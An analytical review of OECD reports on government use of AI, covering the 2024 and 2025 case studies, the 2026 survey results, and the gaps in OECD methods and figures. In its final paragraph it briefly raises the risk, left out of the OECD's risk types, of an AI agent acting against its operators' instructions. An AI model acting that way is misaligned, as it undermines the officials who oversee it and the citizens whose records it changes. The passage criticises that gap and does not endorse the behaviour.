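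This is at best weak evidence that the review helped with data, since Luxembourg might have made the same reforms without it. The comparison is also somewhat circular because the unit uses the same framework to write its recommendations and to score countries. A government that follows the advice will therefore tend to gain points whether or not its services improve.

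## Who wrote the reports on AI in government, and what they found

The OECD has published most of its work on governments' use of AI in a series of reports separate from the Digital Government Index. Staff collected examples of AI in public bodies for the 2024 and 2025 reports, and relied on governments' answers to the index survey for the 2026 Outlook. The examples show what governments try to do with AI, but only the survey indicates how many governments do it.

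### The first papers and the 71 cases

The series began with two working papers from 2019. Ubaldi and colleagues reviewed the public sector's use of emerging technologies, including AI. Jamie Berryhill and colleagues at the Observatory of Public Sector Innovation wrote *Hello, World*, a primer on how AI works and what it could mean for public bodies.

For their 2024 paper, Ubaldi and Zapata drew on a pool of 71 use cases from 31 countries. They sorted AI by the task it performs, the government function it serves and its impact. They argued that AI can make governments more productive, responsive and accountable.

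For example, the Norwegian welfare chatbot's task is conversation, its function is public services, and its main impact is on productivity, because staff have fewer enquiries to answer. It may also make the administration more responsive, but a high share of resolved enquiries does not prove this, because a person can leave a chat with a wrong answer.

The pool had little more than two cases per country, too few to compare countries. The paper called for governments to document their cases systematically and produce better evidence of AI's impact. The 2025 report has far more cases but not much more evidence of impact.

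### The authors of the 2025 report

The OECD (2025) presented *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* as the first report of its kind on how governments use AI. Ubaldi and Zapata had asked much the same question a year earlier, so the report is new mainly in its scale. It covers 200 use cases in 11 functions of government, from tax to justice.

More than one unit worked on the report. According to the OECD's acknowledgements, Berryhill and Zapata drafted chapters 1 to 3, which cover benefits and risks, the analysis of the 200 cases, and the obstacles to using AI. Eleven people from INDIGO, including Ubaldi, drafted chapter 4, on policy, with four colleagues from two other GOV divisions and two consultants.

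Staff outside INDIGO wrote most of Chapter 5, which covers the 11 functions in detail. INDIGO staff wrote the sections on civic participation and public services, other GOV divisions wrote eight sections, and the OECD's Centre for Tax Policy and Administration wrote the one on tax. The acknowledgements list the drafters' divisions but not their units, so it is unclear exactly how much the Digital Government Unit wrote. The first four chapters are a better guide to the unit's own thinking, though the specialists' sections are better sources on subjects such as tax audits.

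### What the 200 cases can show

OECD staff found the cases for Chapter 2, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI across functions*, through desk research, discussions with officials in OECD working parties, and two collections the OECD already maintained. Most cases were in public services, civic participation and justice, and few were in policy evaluation. Governments used AI most for dealing with the public and for internal operations, and less for oversight or policymaking.

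About six in ten cases are meant to automate, streamline or tailor a process. Nearly half are meant to improve decisions or forecasts, and about a third to strengthen accountability or detect anomalies such as fraud. Only 4% are meant to give people outside government a tool for their own purposes. One of these is a chatbot in Jakarta that asks residents to report floods and puts the reports on a public map. These percentages cover the projects' aims and don't measure their results.

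The OECD warns that its findings are "not generalisable" to other government AI projects, because its cases are not a random sample. Tax, for example, has relatively few cases, yet Berryhill and Zapata write in the same chapter that tax administrations have deployed AI widely for years. Delegates to the E-Leaders suggested this is because older systems have become so ordinary that officials no longer report them as AI.

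The method may also help explain why public services ranked first, because one of the OECD's sources was a 2024 open call for innovations that focused on public services. The OECD responds to such doubts by comparing its cases with a European database of nearly 1,500 uses and a Latin American one of about 700, which show similar patterns. This is somewhat reassuring, but these databases are also collections of cases and may share a bias towards projects that governments like to publicise.

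The OECD was surprised that only 9% of the cases automate routine tasks, while 31% help with analysis. It suggests that AI may be moving towards more complex work. But the figures would look like this even without that shift if officials have stopped reporting older automation.

Outsiders cannot count the cases again because the OECD did not publish all 200. Some descriptions also need checking against the numbers. For example, Berryhill and Zapata call 16 of 25 justice cases "almost three quarters", but the share is 64%.

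### The framework and its advice

The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* (chapter 4) sets out what a government should have in place. It lists seven enablers: governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships outside government. Guardrails include laws, guidelines, transparency rules and oversight bodies. Engagement means involving the public, civil servants and other countries.

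For a benefits agency that wants a chatbot, the enablers would be accurate data on benefit rules, staff who understand the system and a contract that lets the agency change supplier. The guardrails would be a person responsible for wrong answers and regular checks on what the chatbot tells people. Engagement would include testing the chatbot with claimants. The OECD does not expect every government to do everything at once, and it wants controls to match the risk of each use.

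The framework also covers whether to use AI at all. The OECD wants officials to understand a problem before they choose a technology, a point it traces to *Hello, World*. It cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found a "surprising lack of evidence" that AI tools are effective. It also warns against automating inefficient processes, as Ubaldi did in 2020.

The report's best-known advice, which Global Government Forum put in its headline, is to start with high-benefit, low-risk uses. But the OECD admits that most governments have no process for measuring benefits and harms, which they would need to identify those uses. Many governments in the sample had not followed the advice. Justice, for example, is one of the functions with the most cases, and the OECD considers AI there potentially high-benefit but also high-risk.

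The OECD also counts failure to adopt AI as a risk. It argues that if governments wait, they will miss savings and better services, fall further behind companies and lack the knowledge to regulate AI. The last point is the most convincing, because officials who have never bought or run an AI system will struggle to judge a supplier's claims.

The evidence for the rest is weaker. In the executive summary, the OECD cites an Alan Turing Institute estimate that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom. This is an estimate of potential rather than actual savings. Berryhill and Zapata write in chapter 1, *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, that governments trail the private sector, but they also cite US census figures in which only 5–6% of businesses used AI to produce goods and services.

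They also accept that the risk of inaction may be impossible to measure. A ministry could therefore use it to justify almost any project. The advice to check whether AI is the right solution partly protects against this.

Zapata later told eolas Magazine that AI is not in itself "an antidote" to low trust in government, but that using it strategically and responsibly can support some of the things that build trust.

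### Risks and failures in the 2025 report

The OECD judged that all 200 cases could pose a risk if their designers or users were careless. It saw possible operational risks, such as technical errors and over-reliance on AI, in 93% of cases. It saw possible ethical risks, such as bias and invasion of privacy, in 56%, though it thinks these are probably present in a large majority of AI uses. It also saw a risk of public resistance in 50% of cases and of excluding people without digital access or skills in 38%. These percentages reflect what OECD staff thought could go wrong and don't measure how often problems occurred.

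Two welfare scandals show the harm more clearly. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent 470,000 incorrect debt notices that no human had verified. In the Netherlands, a biased system wrongly accused 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, targeting those with dual nationality or a migrant background. In a note, the OECD concedes that Robodebt automatically matched data and averaged incomes, which many people would not call AI. The OECD has also produced a separate, EU-funded report on AI in social security.

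The OECD named the two countries, and so was franker than it had been in the 2024 paper. This weakens the suspicion that the approval procedure keeps scandals out of OECD reports, although both cases were already notorious.

Another passage does look like a result of that procedure. The OECD quotes an Australian parliamentary committee's "very grave concern" that AI will soon outpace the government's ability to regulate it. It then adds that such findings do not necessarily represent the Australian Government's views. That caveat reads like a government's comment on a draft, though the OECD does not explain where it came from.

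According to the OECD, many national governments already have processes to deal with the risks of poor data, opacity and misuse. It thinks they pay less attention to digital divides, worse working conditions for public servants and job losses. But citing the Netherlands Court of Audit, the OECD notes that governments may ignore their own requirements, or have an incentive to class a system as low-risk because that means fewer checks. If so, advice to begin with low-risk uses gives officials another reason to class systems that way.

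### What the 2026 survey adds

*Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), Chapter 4 of the OECD's Outlook, uses survey answers from 36 member countries, all except Germany and the United States. At the end of 2024, all of the 36 except Israel used AI in at least one area of government. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, the share of countries using AI in internal processes rose from 70% to 86%, and the share using it in public services rose from 67% to 75%. The share using it in policymaking rose only from 33% to 36%. A third of countries used AI for oversight, which the earlier survey did not cover.

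A government needs only one AI system to be counted among the "35 of 36", so the figure doesn't show how widely each government uses AI. The answers are also not fully consistent. Mexico, Slovenia and Sweden reported using AI in public services in 2023 but not in 2025, yet the OECD's 2025 report describes an AI tool that Sweden's Public Employment Service uses to tailor its support for jobseekers. Swedish officials are more likely to have interpreted the question differently than to have stopped using AI in public services.

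Generative AI made up only 4.5% of recorded cases in the European database, but according to the Outlook, 64% of OECD countries use it for at least one purpose, most often to help public servants draft texts and find information. Both figures can be right because they count different units, and an office assistant that thousands of officials use may count as one project or none. Only seven countries had an accountability framework for errors and misuse of generative AI.

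The table applies the OECD's framework to the survey results.

| Part of the framework | Measure in place by the end of 2024 | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Enablers | AI training for public servants | 32 |
| Enablers | Funding for AI | 32 |
| Enablers | Central support for buying AI | 21 |
| Guardrails | Risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Guardrails | Internal review committee | 12 |
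| Guardrails | Audits after deployment | 11 |
| Guardrails | Public register of algorithms | 6 |
| Engagement | Involvement of service users | 15 |
| Engagement | Channel for feedback or complaints | 8 |

The OECD concludes that governments have principles but few enforceable controls. According to its country tables, 17 of the 36 countries, including Denmark, Italy and Sweden, had no risk assessments, review committees or audits for AI, though 16 of them used AI. Only Australia, Chile, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland had all three controls.

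Even these figures are probably too high. The OECD writes that 14 countries "require" risk assessments, but the survey item covers "tools and/or requirements". Australia is one of the 14, although its tool was then in a pilot with 21 volunteer agencies. The OECD counts Türkiye as having audits, but describes only a strategy that aims to establish them.

However, the survey does not cover later improvements. Australia made impact assessments compulsory for certain uses in late 2025, and most obligations under the EU's AI Act did not yet apply when the survey period ended.

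The OECD also warns that only 10 countries (9 in its own table) have studied the impact of a specific AI use case. The table also covers studies of a whole sector, of government at large and of wider social effects, and 20 of the 36 countries had at least one of the four kinds. The main shortage is therefore of evidence about individual systems, which a ministry needs when deciding whether to expand a pilot. Half the countries told the OECD that they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings, and the OECD reasonably asks what that evidence is.

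Among the chapter's success stories, the OECD reports that a Korean system cut the time for preparing procurement documents by 70%, an Icelandic chatbot deals with 90% of citizens' correspondence, and Brazil's Alice system cut the time for processing audits from 400 days to 8. None of these three governments reported an impact study of a specific AI use case. The figures may well be correct, but the OECD does not explain how they were measured or say whether the quality of the work stayed the same.

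### AI agents and the risks left out

*Digital governments at a turning point* (2026), the opening chapter of the OECD's Outlook, briefly discusses AI agents. Generative AI produces an answer, whereas an agent may update a record, route a case or start a transaction. The OECD therefore wants governments not only to control the underlying model but also to decide which actions an agent may take and when a human must approve them, and to give people a way to challenge or reverse the result.

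The OECD's example of an AI agent in government is Estonia's Bürokratt. In the planned version, a person asks for a new passport and an agent deals with the responsible authority. The project is at an early stage, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that the safeguards work. The chapter has no figures on how many governments use agents. In June 2026, the OECD listed a full report on agentic AI in government and a practical guide to measuring AI's impact as forthcoming. The E-Leaders' working group published an article on agents that September, and it seems to be the newest text in the series.

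These reports regularly discuss bias, opacity, privacy and over-reliance, but give other subjects less attention. Defence and education are not among the 11 functions. In 2025 the OECD listed AI's energy use among the important risks for society but left it out of the five types of risk it defined for governments. None of those types deals specifically with an AI system that acts against its operators' instructions, although operational risk includes "unintended consequences". That omission is harder to defend for an agent that can change a record than it was for a fraud filter that gives an official a score.
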